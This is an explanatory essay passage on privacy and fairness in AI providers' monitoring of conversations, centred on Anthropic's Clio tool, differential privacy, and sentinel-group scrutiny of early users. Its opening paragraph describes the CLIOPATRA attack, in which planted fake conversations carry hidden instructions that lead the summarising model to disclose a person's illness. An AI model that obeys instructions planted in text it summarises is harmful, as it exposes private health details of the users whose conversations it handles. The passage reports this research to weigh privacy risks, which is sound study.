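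Even summaries can reveal private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed this in *CLIOPATRA* by attacking their own copy of Clio. Their attacker knows a person's age, sex and at least one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. The attacker writes fake conversations that mention the known details, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster as the person's real conversation. The fake conversations also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the illness in its description. In tests on made-up medical conversations, the attack recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it reported one. It succeeded less often when Clio processed more conversations at once.

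Testers at Imperial College London had audited the data from Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations. Such an attacker needs to see the summaries, so the objection is stronger against publishing them than against showing them to a few investigators.

*Urania* (2025) proposes summarising conversations with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect the results. This would protect people better, but it would also help hide a misuse that only one person practises. Anthropic's own investigators face less of this conflict because their safety work has weaker privacy protections. When they use Clio to look for misuse, they keep even very small clusters and can trace results back to individual accounts, though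 only a few authorised staff may see these results.

Extra checks on early users also raise an objection about fairness. A provider that examines one group more closely than others will catch and punish more people in that group for the same conduct, and it will make more mistakes about them. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged programming questions related to security, along with job applications and the fighting abilities of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Claude's early users included many programmers, so extra checks would probably expose more programmers to such errors.

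Choosing people by language or country is harder to defend. Reviewing more accounts in fast-growing languages might reveal the Burmese scam sooner, but it would also subject honest Burmese speakers to more scrutiny than honest English speakers. Tamkin and colleagues raise a related concern about group privacy, which is that combined data can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members.

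Scanning everyone is not clearly kinder than watching a sentinel group. On a service with ten million users, the test in the example would wrongly flag about 10,000 people, compared with 60 in the enriched group. Each innocent person examined has the same one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm under either scheme, but the sentinel scheme examines far fewer people. The victims of misuse matter too, and they usually have no say in when a provider releases a system or how closely it monitors users.

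A provider can reduce the unfairness by responding to an alarm with a careful review instead of an automatic ban. Anthropic took this approach with Clio in 2024, when it did not act against accounts based on clusters alone. The provider could also tell people, before they try a new feature, that staff may review some accounts closely during the feature's first weeks. Anyone who objected could wait until that period ended, although misusers could do the same.

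Choosing some of the watched accounts at random from all users would spread the burden more evenly, make it harder to avoid scrutiny by signing up late, and give the provider a comparison group. But if early users are five times more likely than the average user to misuse the system, an account chosen at random is only a fifth as likely to belong to a misuser as one chosen from early users.
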